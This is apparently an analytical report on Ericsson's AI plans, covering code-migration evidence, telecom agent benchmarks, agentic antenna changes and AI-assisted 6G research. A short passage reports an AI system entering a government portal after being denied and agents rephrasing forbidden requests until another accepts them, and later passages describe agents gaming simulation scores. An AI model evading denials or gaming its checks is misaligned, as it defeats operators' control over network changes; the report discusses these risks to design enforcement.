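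| Reservoir simulator, Fortran to C++ | 40,000 lines | Old program ran, but had no tests | Parity tests | Approving designs, helping agents, reviewing code | Core functions in C++; no figures for time or cost |
| Google identifiers, 32 to 64 bits | 595 changes | Good search tools and existing tests | Compiling and testing | 3 developers and 306 reviewers | Model made 69% of edits; developers estimated half the time |
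| Google tests, JUnit 3 to 4 | 5,359 files | Complete list of old tests | Compiling and running the tests | Review by the owners | 3 months; 87% of AI-written code unchanged |
| Bloomberg C++ build files | 2,039 proposed changes | Regular old format | Compiling and testing | Review by the owners | 34% accepted |
| Bloomberg Python packaging | 294 proposed changes | Very varied programs | Packaging checks | Review, testing and deployment by the owners | 11% accepted |
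| Shopping-centre software, Visual Basic 6 to C# | 36,000 lines | Old program ran; its engineer listed the requirements | Whatever the agent chose to run | None during the migration | 70% of requirements met |

Only the first and last projects translated software from one programming language to another. They are the most relevant to Ericsson, and their results suggest it should plan for a lot of human involvement. The Google and Bloomberg projects are better evidence of what happens after a model has written the code.

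The state of the existing code can also limit how far a migration project gets. In *Leveraging LLMs for Automated Translation of Legacy Code*, Solovyeva, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) studied a Dutch financial institution with 2.5 million lines of PL/SQL that lacked consistent documentation and automated tests. They could try only ten files of 43 to 83 lines. Translations made using examples similar to each file scored between 0% and 87%, where the score is the share of code that needed no changes multiplied by the share of tests passed. Current models would do better, but the institution would still lack automated tests.

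### Why the reports favour successes

Companies have little reason to publish failed migrations, and they often start with the work most likely to succeed. Bloomberg tried its approach in five areas of technology, and Corchero and colleagues reported on the two that grew into large campaigns. Google's developers began with small identifiers while they learned to use their system. Nikolov and colleagues reported an estimated time saving of 89% when Google replaced an old Java library for dates and times, but that figure covers small groups of files. The work was unfinished, and some large groups were causing difficulties.

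The people who write these reports usually also built the system. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that the three developers who estimated the time saving had helped develop the tool. Mistral has a more direct interest, since it sells this kind of work. This doesn't make the reports false, but an outsider might have asked different questions, such as how many hours it took to build the tool.

The comparison with manual work is often an estimate too. *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, by Covey-Brandt, reports that Airbnb migrated almost 3,500 test files in six weeks and had expected the job to take a year and a half by hand. Software estimates are often wrong, and nobody will redo the migration by hand to check this one. The saving could still be large even if it was far smaller than estimated.

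Measuring the share of code written by AI requires no estimate, but that share is not the same as time saved. A model could write 70% of the characters and leave the most difficult 30%, or write unnecessary code that somebody has to remove. Nikolov and colleagues found that a person had to undo at least some of the model's edits in most of the identifier changes.

Comparison groups are rare because a company needs only one new version of its software, and paying two teams to write it would double the cost. Ericsson could make a comparison more cheaply by taking modules of similar size and difficulty and choosing at random which ones engineers migrate with the customised model and which ones they migrate by hand or with a general agent. This would be more reliable than a comparison with the year-long manual migration that Salamanca described, because the engineers on that project may have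 started with easier code and the company has presumably learned from the project.

Bloomberg's report and the shopping-centre study are the most informative because they count failures. Their results are also the least impressive, partly because Bloomberg's migrations were low priority and the other study lacked human help.

### Timing and special hardware

Mistral says the Fortran program was a favourable case because engineers could run it on its own. The company expects more difficulty where software depends on external systems or where nobody can run the old version. Much telecom software exchanges messages with phones, radios and other computers, so its tests need recordings or simulations of that traffic.

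Ericsson has not said what its old code does. If it is an internal tool, such as one that prepares settings or analyses test results, the Fortran project may be a fairly good guide. If the code runs in a live network, parity tests would have to cover much more than outputs.

One example is the longest running time, because an average can hide missed deadlines. Suppose a translated function misses its deadline once in a million 5G slots. A test of 10,000 slots would probably not catch this, but at 2,000 slots a second it would happen about every eight minutes in a busy cell. Such delays are easy to introduce in C++, because a program that allocates memory while it runs may occasionally have to wait for it.

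Old code may also depend on how a particular chip does arithmetic. Many signal processors can cap results at the largest number they can store. With 16-bit numbers, that limit is 32,767, so 30,000 + 10,000 gives 32,767. If a translation uses ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the result wraps around to −25,536, and a very strong signal looks like a strong signal of the opposite sign. Tests with weak signals would still pass, so the tests need values on both sides of the limit, as with Google's identifiers.

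A test laboratory cannot reproduce every network, even with the old hardware or an accurate simulator. Google introduced the changes to its two most widely used identifiers gradually and watched for problems. Ericsson would similarly have good reason to release migrated code to a few sites first.

### Concurrency and a private language

PLEX, the proprietary language of Ericsson's AXE switches, is an example of how such languages can have features that are not obvious. It may or may not be the language in the Mistral project.

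A telephone switch handles many calls at once. *A Formal Semantics for PLEX*, by Erikson and Lisper, describes how PLEX divides this work into jobs, places them in four queues with different priorities and runs them one after another. According to *Two Formal Semantics for PLEX* (Lindhult and Lisper, 2005), AXE runs this software on a single processor, and a job that has started keeps control until it finishes or gives way. Jobs share data, but a programmer does not have to worry that another job will change it halfway through a calculation.

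A modern processor can run several jobs at the same time, which removes that protection. Take the earlier C++ translation of the invented `TAKE` statement, which reads the first free channel from a list and then removes it. Suppose that channels 7 and 8 are free and two calls arrive together:

1. Call A reads the first channel on the list, 7.
2. Call B reads the first channel on the list, which is still 7.
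3. Call A removes the first channel, leaving 8.
4. Call B removes the first channel, leaving an empty list.

Both callers now have channel 7, and channel 8 is missing from the list although nobody is using it. The translated code works correctly when only one job runs at a time, so a parity test that handles calls one after another will pass.

Repeating the test with two calls may not reveal the fault either, because it depends on the exact order of the steps. Two jobs of three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and two jobs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756. Engineers can use tools that look for unprotected shared data, or lock the list so that only one job can use it at a time. A lock makes the other jobs wait, which affects timing. Engineers could also keep the old rule and run all the jobs on one processor core, but then the software would gain little from a modern chip.

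The old code contains no instruction to protect the list, because the switch made one unnecessary. A model given only the source code could easily miss the requirement, just as the agent in the study by Alves and colleagues tended to miss rules that were not explicit in the code. Lindhult and Lisper had to write one definition of PLEX for the existing switch and another for an experimental machine that runs jobs in parallel. Ericsson would have to specify the same distinction for any model that translates such code.

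Private languages may also lack a precise definition. Lindhult and Lisper (2004), in a paper also called *A Formal Semantics for PLEX*, wrote that until then only the language's single implementation had defined what PLEX programs mean. When the manual for such a language is unclear about what a statement does, engineers have to run it on the old system to find out.

This would make Mistral's documentation method riskier. The agents on the Fortran project were describing a public language already covered in models' training data. Ziftci and colleagues found that their model did less of the work in Dart than in Java or C++ because its training data included too little Dart, even though Dart is also public. An agent that misinterprets a private language can write a fluent but wrong description. For example, it might wrongly write that `HOLD CH 30` reserves a channel for 30 seconds. If a second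 agent uses that description to translate the code and a third uses it to write the test, the test will not catch the error.

A reference value from the old system, which releases the channel after 0.3 seconds, would expose the mistake. Ericsson therefore has even more reason than the energy operator to build parity tests first. A customised model should make fewer such mistakes, but its output would still need a check from outside the model.

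### What Ericsson would have to publish

To show that its migration has succeeded, Ericsson would need to publish these figures:

- **Amount of code:** how many lines it has migrated and put into service, how many remain, and how many it tried to migrate but abandoned.
- **Working time:** the total hours per thousand lines, including the preparation of training data, tests, reviews and corrections.
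- **A fair comparison:** the same hours for similar modules that engineers migrated by hand and with a general agent, preferably with modules assigned at random.
- **Parity:** the share of modules that passed at the first attempt and after correction, and how much of the old code the tests exercised.
- **Omissions:** the share of required functions missing from the new code, measured against a list that engineers made before the migration.
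- **Performance:** the longest running times and the memory use of the old and new code, if the code has deadlines.
- **Faults after release:** the number per thousand lines over at least a year, compared with code that engineers migrated by hand.
- **Maintenance:** how long engineers who did not work on the migration need to understand and change the new code.

Ericsson could publish most of these as percentages or ratios without revealing which of its products contain old code. The hours spent and the faults found later matter most, and they are best reported together because a team can finish sooner by checking less.

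## Benchmarks and network trials of telecom agents

The AI agents promised in the February release are for complex workflows in Ericsson's own Networks organisation. Ericsson is also building agents that help operators run their networks. Le Maistre ended his article on the Mistral deal by noting that Vivo, a Brazilian operator, was already testing an agent-based service from Ericsson. Ericsson built that service with Amazon in a separate project.

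An agent for Ericsson's engineers might read a fault report, find the software it concerns and choose the team to handle it. If it chooses the wrong team, the repair starts late. An operator's agent might change the direction of an antenna, and a mistake there can cut off people's phones within seconds. Operators' agents also work with different software, the systems that manage the network and bill customers. De Looper (2026) reports in *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* that agents coordinate both prices and network changes in Ericsson's new design for those systems.

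Most published tests concern agents for network operators. The tests are still relevant to the Mistral agreement, because agents for operators and agents for Ericsson's own engineers both have to understand alarms, logs and one manufacturer's equipment. But the tests can't show whether an agent would save Ericsson's engineers time.

### ZTE's TeleCom-Bench

The most detailed test comes from ZTE, a Chinese network equipment maker that competes with Ericsson. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) describes 22,678 test items. Of these, 17,442 cover telecom theory, standards and product knowledge, and the other 5,236 come from the work of agents in live networks.

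To create the live-network items, the researchers collected fault logs, settings and performance measurements from large commercial networks. They had specialised agents work on real problems in those networks and recorded each step. They applied the agents' changes to the live network, within safety limits, and compared its performance before and after. They kept a record only if the changes improved performance by a statistically significant amount and set off no alarms. Senior engineers corrected any remaining errors in the reasoning.

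This amounts to a trial of agents in live networks, but Xiao and colleagues did not report how many changes they had to discard. That number would be more useful to an operator than any of the published scores, because the benchmark would look the same whether nine in ten of the agents' changes failed or nearly all of them worked.

The researchers divided the agents' work into six tasks. One of their examples is a request to optimise the cells near Zhangjiang Metro Entrance, which have been overloaded in the early morning.

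1. **Intent recognition:** decide what kind of request this is, here a problem with capacity.
2. **Entity extraction:** pick out the place ("Zhangjiang Metro Entrance") and the time ("early morning").
3. **Event verification:** check the network's measurements to see whether the problem is real.
4. **Tool invocation:** choose the right software tools and put them in the right order.
5. **Root cause diagnosis:** work out what is causing the problem.
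6. **Solution generation:** write a repair plan using a given list of tools.

The table shows each model's score in per cent.

| Model | Intent | Entities | Verification | Tools | Diagnosis | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.1 | 95.7 | 59.0 | 84.7 | 60.9 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.5 | 99.7 | 72.7 | 45.5 | 71.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.9 | 99.7 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 63.0 | 5.6 |
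| Gemini 2.5 | 92.9 | 99.7 | 71.9 | 90.8 | 49.3 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 93.9 | 99.7 | 81.9 | 93.2 | 48.6 | 14.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 13.0 | 56.5 | 26.6 | 9.6 |
| Doubao-pro | 93.4 | 99.7 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 61.3 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.5 | 99.7 | 52.9 | 84.5 | 57.9 | 8.5 |

Xiao and colleagues summarise the results as over 90% for understanding requests and about 30% for generating solutions, but only Doubao-pro reached 30%, and the eight models averaged 14%. They conclude that current models are competent at diagnosis but fail as field engineers.

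The praise for diagnosis seems generous given the detailed results. The diagnosis score is the average of two tests, and Qwen3-235B scored 99.5% on one and 43.5% on the other, which involves analysing alarms. Six of the eight models got less than half of the alarm test right.

#### How a sensible plan can score zero

The low scores for solutions are also harder to interpret than they look, because the researchers required an exact match with a reference answer. In one example, an alarm came from a 5G base station whose capacity for carrying radio data had become fragmented, like free space on a disk. The input included the recommended repair, a command that clears the fragments. The reference plan is to clear the fragments, check whether the alarm has stopped, and notify a person.

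One model's plan was to check whether the alarm had stopped, clear the fragments if it had not, and then check again. Another model's plan added a different way to clear them and ended by handing the problem to technical support. An engineer might accept either plan, but neither matches the reference. The first does have a weakness, because it has no step for reporting a failed repair.

The live-network checks don't solve this problem, because they show only that the reference plan worked, and another plan might have worked too. A fairer test would be to run each model's plan in a simulator and check whether the alarm stopped.

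The results by language also suggest that the form of the answer strongly affects the score. Gemini 2.5 scored 44.4% on solutions in Chinese and 0.5% in English, while GLM-4.7 scored 2.7% in Chinese and 16.6% in English. A model that can plan a repair in one language presumably has the technical knowledge to do it in the other. The detailed results also list Qwen3-235B at zero in both languages, which does not match the 4.7% in the main table.

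In other ways, the benchmark is easier than the real job. Each task starts with correct information, so a wrong diagnosis does not spoil the repair plan that follows. If one fault had to pass through all six tasks with Doubao-pro's scores, and the errors were independent, the model would get everything right about 12% of the time:

$$0.934 \times 0.997 \times 0.805 \times 0.873 \times 0.613 \times 0.307 \approx 0.12$$

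This is only a rough guide, because the six sets of items come from different situations. A real agent could also notice that an alarm had not stopped and try something else.

#### What carries over to Ericsson

All eight models date from 2025, and none comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Mistral, so the exact scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Ericsson base stations also have their own alarms, commands and repair procedures, so a model that did well on ZTE's tests could still do badly on Ericsson's products.

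The results on questions about wireless products may be the most useful to Ericsson. The eight models scored between 23% and 73% on these questions, and the smaller Qwen model beat the larger one. Xiao and colleagues think knowledge of a manufacturer's own documents matters more here than model size. Ericsson has a large private collection of such documents, which supports its plan to customise models for its own work. The benchmark doesn't show whether training on the documents would work better than letting a model search them.

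### Models trained on telecom documents

*OTel* (Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project in which the American operator AT&T, the mobile industry association GSMA and several universities tested what telecom training adds to existing models. More than 100 experts contributed about 1.1 million examples based on telecom standards, industry papers and academic research.

Much of this material was poor. When the researchers trained search models on separate portions of it, the best model ranked the right passage first 71% of the time and the worst model 4%. They removed unclear, irrelevant and repeated examples, which left 326,767. Ericsson is likely to find similar problems in its own old documents and would need time to clean them before training.

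The researchers then trained 30 models, updating all their weights. Ten were embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages on similar subjects. Three were rerankers, which put the best search results first. The other 17 were language models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, based on open models from Google, Alibaba, Mistral and others.

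Training raised the language models' scores by 3.7 to 10.0 percentage points. A 27-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 88.2%. A model with only 1.2 billion parameters scored 74.4%, which could be good enough for simple questions on a small computer.

Search improved far more. The researchers measured the rerankers by mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

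Here $N$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ is the position of the first relevant passage for question $i$. If the first relevant passages for three questions are in first, second and fourth place, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. The rerankers scored between 0.35 and 0.42 before training and all scored above 0.94 afterwards, so the trained rerankers nearly always put a relevant passage first.

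A company that wants its engineers to find answers in manuals may do better to start by training the search program rather than the language model. This is also cheaper, since even a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters did well.

The language models' gains should be interpreted with some caution. Each model received relevant passages with the question, so the test measured how well it used them rather than its knowledge of telecoms. OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model judged the answers against reference answers. The trained models had learned from answers of the same kind as the references, so some of the gain may come from imitating the references' style.

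Tavakkoli and colleagues also tested the models on a random tenth of their own data. They do not describe keeping whole documents out of training, which Finkler and colleagues found necessary with IBM's code. One question about a paragraph could therefore be in the training data and another in the test data, in which case the scores would overstate how well the models handle new documents.

The study compared each trained model with its own base model and not with the strongest general models. It therefore shows that telecom training helps a small open model, but not that the trained model does better than a current Claude or GPT model given the same passages.

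Other telecom benchmarks also focus on documents. Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) built *MM-Telco* from the standards of 3GPP, the body that defines mobile technology. It includes 10,000 multiple-choice questions, tasks with network diagrams, and 500 questions about choosing filters for recorded network traffic. The skills it tests could help Ericsson's engineers read standards or investigate a fault. Neither MM-Telco nor OTel requires a model to change anything in a live network.

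### From a goal to a network change

An operator's agent has to plan repairs as well as answer questions, and each plan has to pass several checks before it reaches the network. *Industry perspective*, a joint paper by Ericsson and the Australian operator Telstra, divides the work among agents that measure, diagnose, propose and act. The example below is invented, but its steps follow Ericsson's descriptions.

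Suppose an operator wants at least 95% of the phones in a shopping district to get 10 megabits per second in the evening, but only 88% do now.

An agent collects data from the district's cells. Cell A uses 95% of its capacity between 6 and 9 pm, while its neighbour, cell B, uses 40%.

**Diagnosis.** Another agent looks for the cause. A slow cell could have a broken radio, interference or a damaged fibre, and each needs a different fix. Here the agent finds no fault, but many phones at the edge of cell A have a weak signal, so sending them data takes up a lot of capacity. Cell B could serve them better.

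The agent proposes tilting cell A's antenna downwards. This would weaken the signal at the edge of that cell, and phones there would switch to cell B.

**Simulation.** Before making the change, the system tries it in a digital twin, a simulation that uses data from the real network. It predicts these results:

| Downward tilt | Phones getting 10 Mbit/s | Streets without coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88% | 0 |
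| 2 degrees | 96% | 0 |
| 5 degrees | 98% | 1 |

Ericsson describes scoring proposals on performance, cost, risk and the service promised to customers. If the system added these scores together, a small gain for thousands of phones could outweigh the loss of coverage in one street, where someone might then be unable to make an emergency call. The operator needs to make coverage a fixed limit, so that the system rejects the 5-degree change however well it scores on speed.

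The simulation can also be wrong. If its map lacks a new building that blocks the signal from cell B, the 2-degree change could leave a street without coverage. The operator therefore has to test the change beforehand and monitor the network afterward.

Another rApp might make a conflicting request to switch off cell B at 8 pm to save energy. Either change could be harmless alone, but together they would leave the edge of cell A with a weak signal and no neighbouring cell to take over. According to Ericsson's *Accelerating autonomous network optimization*, the company's automation platform detects and resolves conflicts between rApps that request changes at the same time.

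The operator's rules determine whether a person has to approve a change. A small adjustment to one antenna might go ahead automatically, while a change to a hundred cells might need an engineer's approval.

The system saves the antenna's current tilt setting, adjusts the tilt and monitors the results. If more calls drop, it restores the saved setting.

The operator needs a fair comparison to check the results, because traffic falls late in the evening and comparing 10 pm with 8 pm would make almost any change look successful. It could compare the results with the same hour and weekday in earlier weeks, or include similar cells where it changed nothing.

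Rollback can't restore calls that have already dropped. A bad change might also cut the management link to the base station, in which case the command to reverse it would never arrive. One solution is for the base station to restore the old setting by itself unless it receives confirmation within a few minutes.

#### Who enforces the limits?

Writing the rules into an agent's instructions is not enough, because the agent may misread them or find a way around them. Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) mentions a recent case of an AI system getting into an Australian government portal after the portal denied its first request. Ericsson's *Networks that reason and act* (July 2026) raises the same danger in telecom networks, where an agent could rephrase a forbidden request until another agent accepts it.

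The system that carries out changes therefore has to enforce the agent's limits itself. If an agent is not allowed to tilt an antenna by more than two degrees, the system should refuse a larger change, whatever reason the agent gives. Ericsson's white paper also proposes that agents state the result they expect from a change, so that another program can check it before the change is made.

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if people have time to think about each decision. If agents proposed 500 changes a day and an engineer needed five minutes to review each, the reviews would take about 42 hours a day, and an operator would need more than five people doing nothing else. With fewer people, the operator would have to let some changes through automatically or accept that engineers would approve many without proper checks.

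Operators are still cautious about letting agents act without people. In November 2026, Pearce said agents analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions. Having them make and carry out decisions on their own was still a longer-term ambition.

### Ericsson's rApp service and the test at Vivo

Ericsson launched its agent-based rApp service in February 2026, shortly before the Mistral deal. The service runs on Amazon's cloud. An operator's engineer can describe a problem in ordinary language, and a supervising agent assigns work to specialised agents. Some find cells that are performing badly, while others explain the cause or suggest new settings.

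The operator decides which data the service can access and which changes it can make. Amazon's tools can require approval for risky changes and record what the agents do. Ericsson says operators can run the service with or without human supervision, so they do not necessarily give up control of the network by using it.

Vivo, with about 103 million connections, is a large customer for a first test. A Vivo director said the company "will explore" the service, with a focus on network capacity and automation, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. The launch announcement contained plans but no results. It did not include the number of cells in the test, the changes the agents had made or how often an engineer had rejected their advice.

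Alongside its description of the service, Ericsson reports 98% accuracy, 54% faster resolution of problems in cells, and a 75% reduction in the time and effort needed for optimisation. It also reports 43% higher download speeds in cells with problems and a 4% improvement in how efficiently the network uses radio frequencies. Ericsson credits these figures to its wider work with more than 60 operators. They are not results from Vivo, and they don't measure what the new language-based agents add to Ericsson's older optimisation software.

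The figures are also hard to interpret without more detail. Ericsson says the 98% refers to detecting anomalies. If only 1% of cells have a problem, a program that never reports one is right about 99% of cells but finds none of the problems. An operator would need to know what share of real problems the software finds and how many of its warnings are false.

The 43% improvement applies only to cells that already had problems. If those were 5% of an operator's cells and had the same average speed as the others, the gain across the whole network would be about 2%. Problem cells are probably slower than average, so the overall gain would be even smaller. Some cells would also have recovered without help, for example after a festival ended.

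Ericsson's July white paper makes more cautious claims about agents that find and repair faults. It reports "significant reductions" in repair times in early deployments but gives no number. It also estimates that agents could resolve up to 70% of routine incidents automatically, but how much work that would save depends on what counts as routine. If half of all incidents are routine, 70% of them is 35% of the total, and engineers would still have to handle the difficult ones.

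The rApp service also complicates the argument that Ericsson is becoming a European supplier of "sovereign" AI, because its main agent product for operators currently depends on an American cloud company. Ericsson says, however, that an operator can keep its data in a chosen region.

### The work with Telstra

Ericsson is working with Telstra on how to give agents knowledge that is missing from public sources, a problem that also matters to the Mistral project. In October 2025, they agreed to work on what they call a knowledge plane, an organised record of a network's equipment, rules and dependencies that agents can consult before making a decision.

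TM Forum's *Telstra and Ericsson turn information into knowledge*, a sponsored article, gives the example of a stadium broadcaster that wants more capacity to send video. The emergency services use the same 5G network and have priority. The knowledge plane, which does not itself change anything in the network, records that the broadcaster would accept HD video instead of 4K. An agent can then suggest HD, which would leave enough capacity for the emergency services.

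This approach is closer to retrieval than to customising a model, so it works only if somebody writes down the rules and keeps them current. A model customised to handle Ericsson's private terms could also use a knowledge plane.

TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) reported that the agreement includes a technology lab to develop ideas and "proof points" to test them. The joint paper by Ericsson and Telstra gives a detailed design but no trial results. In November 2026, RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026) still described the move to systems that plan and make changes safely as gradual.

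The paper's main argument for autonomy is that changes made by people cause about 80% of major outages. But people design nearly all network changes today, so they cause most of the failures. The figure is evidence that changes are risky, but not that agents would make them more safely.

A fair comparison between people and agents would use outages per change, for changes of similar difficulty. The paper does not provide those figures. If people made 10,000 changes and caused 8 outages, while agents made 1,000 changes and caused 2, people would have caused 80% of the outages, but their failure rate would be 0.08%, compared with 0.2% for agents.

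At the MWC trade show in 2026, Telstra announced that software had detected an unplanned failure in its live telecom cloud and moved important network programs to working computers within minutes. Red Hat, an American software company, describes its platform as central to that test. The result shows that automatic recovery can work outside a laboratory, but it is weak evidence for Ericsson's agents. One successful recovery also can't show how often the system would fail.

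### AI inside radio equipment

Ericsson also uses AI inside its radios and baseband computers, and it launched new radios and software with such AI around the time of the Mistral deal. These products use small signal-processing models that do not read instructions or write plans, so their results are not evidence of whether language-model agents work.

One suitable job is choosing how much data to put into each radio symbol, the smallest unit of the signal. With 64-QAM, a common method, each symbol carries 6 bits. With 256-QAM it carries 8, but noise is more likely to cause errors. If 10% of transmissions fail with 256-QAM, each symbol carries an average of 7.2 useful bits, which is still more than 6. If 40% fail, the average falls to 4.8, and 64-QAM would be better as long as it made few errors.

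The best choice changes as a person walks behind a building or a bus passes. A small model can use recent measurements to predict signal quality a few milliseconds ahead. If it predicts well, the network can use 256-QAM more often without losing too many transmissions, and download speeds rise. The model's input and output are just numbers, so it can be small enough to run within the time limit of a 5G slot.

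A large language model is too slow for this work. It might help an engineer write or test the software that controls the radio, but a rise in download speed from the small model would not show that the large model had been good at helping the engineer.

Ericsson separates these fast decisions from the work of rApps, which translate an operator's goals into settings and supervise the network. Ericsson says its network optimisation software makes more than 100 million AI calculations a day across 13 million sites. That is about eight per site per day, whereas a 5G scheduler makes decisions 2,000 times a second.

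Many of the models behind Ericsson's rApps are not language models. A conventional model may find a badly performing cell, and a language model may then explain the result to an engineer. Ericsson would have to test the system with and without the language model to find out how much the language model contributed to a successful repair.

### What operators say about agents

Analysys Mason, a telecom research firm, surveyed some of the largest operators for *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (Daniels, 2026). Of these operators, 90% considered agentic AI critical to reaching "Level 4" autonomy. They also expected the amount of automation delivered by rApps to more than triple within two years.

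Level 4 is the second-highest level on the network autonomy scale from TM Forum, an industry association. A Level 4 network can predict problems and handle much of its own operation, although people still set its goals and limits. Few operators are close to this level. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6% said they had a highly autonomous network. Ericsson cites a 2025 TM Forum survey in which most operators placed themselves at Level 1 or 2 and hoped to reach Level 4 in 2030.

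The Analysys Mason survey is useful evidence of what large operators want to buy, but much weaker evidence that the products work, because a manager can call agents critical without having used one. Its results may not apply to smaller operators, which have fewer engineers and less money for new systems. Ericsson, which helped present the results, sells rApps and so had an interest in drawing attention to the demand.

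Even when operators report actual savings, the cause can be unclear. Suppose an operator had 50 easy faults that took one hour each to repair and 50 hard ones that took five hours each, for an average of three hours. The next year, it had 75 easy faults and 25 hard ones, and the average fell to two hours. The operator could truthfully report that its average repair time fell by a third after it introduced agents, although each type of fault took as long to repair as before.

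As with code migration, randomly assigning similar fault reports to engineers with and without an agent would give a fairer comparison. Such a test would be easier for Ericsson than for an operator working in a live network, because Ericsson controls who receives each report and can correct an agent's mistake before it affects anyone's phone.

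## Simulation and prototype studies of AI-assisted 6G research

Ericsson's February release describes the 6G part of the Mistral agreement only as "AI-assisted development for 6G research". The phrase suggests language models that help engineers design the new system. Much of the literature on AI and 6G is instead about AI that would run inside the finished network. *Agentic Wireless Communication for 6G* (2026), for instance, discusses agents in the physical layer, the part of a radio system that turns bits into signals and back.

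Unlike AI inside a radio, an engineer's AI assistant can take all night to run a simulation. An engineer could also use a language model to design a small neural network for a radio.

### The 6G timetable

3GPP's current set of standards, Release 20, includes studies of 6G but no 6G specifications, according to ATIS's *3GPP Release 20* (2026). The specifications will come in Release 21, whose dates 3GPP agreed on in June 2026. The table combines dates from Qualcomm (2026), IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* and Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*.

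| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to early or mid-2027 | Technical studies |
| March 2027 | 3GPP approves the scope of the 6G radio specifications |
| June 2028 | Core network architecture complete |
| September 2028 | Physical layer functions frozen |
| December 2028 | Protocols frozen |
| March 2029 | Message formats frozen, first 6G release complete |
| 2030 | First commercial systems, as Ericsson expects |

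3GPP has already decided that 6G base stations will transmit with a form of OFDM, which spreads data over many narrow frequencies. It has also decided that modulation will start from uniform QAM, in which the possible signal values form a regular grid, and that 6G will largely reuse 5G's error-correcting codes. An idea that needs a new waveform is therefore probably too late for the first 6G release.

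3GPP standards mainly define what a transmitter sends, and manufacturers decide how their receivers decode it. If AI helps Ericsson find a better way to decode signals from phones, the company can put it in its base stations without asking 3GPP to change the standard. AI-assisted research might therefore bring practical benefits soonest in receiver design.

Ericsson's own 6G research had reached outdoor trials by late 2026. Le Maistre (2026), in *Telia trials 6G with Ericsson*, reported that a trial had begun with the Swedish operator Telia. According to TeleSemana's *Telia y Ericsson inician pruebas de campo preestándar de 6G en Suecia* (2026), it uses pre-standard equipment in the upper 6 GHz band and measures coverage, uplink capacity, reliability and delay. The companies did not say how many sites were involved. In October, Ericsson and the American operator Verizon had completed a pre-standard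 6G call at 7 GHz in California.

Ericsson expects AI to make phones send much more data, and wants 6G to use radio spectrum efficiently and run on reusable infrastructure (Blackman, 2026, *Ericsson sees six-fold jump in uplink demand*). The company forecasts 590 million 6G subscriptions by 2032, about 6% of all mobile subscriptions (Baburajan, 2026, *Ericsson Mobility Report*). Neither Ericsson nor Mistral has said whether a Mistral model has contributed to any of this research.

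### One research task from idea to standard

Base stations regularly send pilots, which are symbols whose values the phone knows in advance. The phone compares these values with what it receives to estimate how the radio channel has distorted the signal. Pilots carry no data. Suppose two of the 14 symbols in a slot are pilots, and an engineer suspects one would be enough for people who are walking. The numbers below are invented.

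A language model can help at the start by searching papers and 3GPP documents for similar proposals. It may cite a document that doesn't exist, which the engineer will discover when trying to open it, but an earlier proposal that the model missed is harder to notice. The idea would increase the amount of data sent by at most 8.3%, since it uses 13 data symbols instead of 12.

The model then writes the simulation and could easily give the simulated phone the true state of the channel instead of an estimate based on the pilots. The program would run without errors, and fewer pilots would always look better because the phone wouldn't need any. To catch this mistake, the engineer can remove all the pilots. If the phone still decodes the data as well as before, the program is wrong.

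A run sends many blocks of data and counts how many the phone fails to decode. Suppose that 2% fail with two pilots and 5% with one. Using one pilot then raises the useful data per slot from 0.98 × 12 = 11.76 symbols to 0.95 × 13 = 12.35, a gain of 5%. There would be no gain if more than 9.5% of blocks failed with one pilot. After 5 failures in 100 blocks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, so the run is too short to show whether one pilot is better. After 500 failures in 10,000 blocks, the range is 4.6% to 5.4%.

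The model might write that one pilot is enough for "mobile users", although the run tested only walking speeds. In a fast car, the channel can change too much during a slot for a single pilot to track. To guard against such overgeneralization, engineers can choose the test speeds and surroundings before the run and withhold some of them from the agent.

Ericsson would then submit a written contribution to a 3GPP working group. A model could draft it and compare it with competitors' proposals. Kumar and colleagues also suggest using models to summarise meetings and find inconsistencies and duplicates among proposals. They warn that specifications, meeting notes and contributions differ in format and complexity, so models need further training to handle them. If the draft relies on a withdrawn version of a specification, Ericsson's standards engineers should notice. Other companies can check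 the contribution's technical claim with their own simulators, and they have a commercial reason to look for mistakes.

An agent can repeat the middle steps many times without help. *Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications* (2026) describes a loop in which agents design an algorithm, write the code, simulate it, analyse the failures and try again. Checking the simulation is more important in such a loop, because if designs with fewer pilots always score better, the agent will keep removing pilots.

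### Nvidia's search for radio algorithms

Ericsson does not appear to have published a test of language models in 6G research. The most detailed published test comes from the chip company Nvidia. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, The AI Telco Engineer. In their earlier paper, *The AI Telco Engineer* (2026), the system produced algorithms within hours for estimating radio channels and choosing data rates. These algorithms matched conventional ones and sometimes beat them.

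In the later version, one language model proposes ideas, and 32 agents write and test programs based on them. The agents can use but not change the evaluation program, which measures each algorithm's errors and running time. The best results and a random selection of others inform the next round of ideas.

The first task was to write a detector, the part of a receiver that works out which symbols the transmitter sent. The signal used OTFS, a method of arranging data according to delay and movement in the channel. The score compares the new detector's block error rate with that of a conventional reference detector at each signal-to-noise ratio $s$ in a set $S$:

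$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{\text{BLER}_{\text{new}}(s)}{\text{BLER}_{\text{ref}}(s)}$$

If the reference loses 10% of blocks at one setting and 1% at another, and the new detector loses 6% and 0.5%, the score is (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55, where lower is better.

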